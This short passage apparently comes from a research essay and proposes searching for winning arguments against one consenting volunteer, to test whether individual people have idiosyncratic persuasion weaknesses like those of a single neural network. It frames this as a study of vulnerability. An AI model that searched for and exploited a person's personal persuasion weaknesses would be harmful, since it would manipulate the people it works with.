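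Running the same search on one consenting volunteer would test for personal weaknesses. If the winning arguments keep persuading that volunteer on new topics but have no special effect on anyone else, people have peculiarities like those of a single network. This is the hardest of these experiments because all the verdicts have to come from one person.
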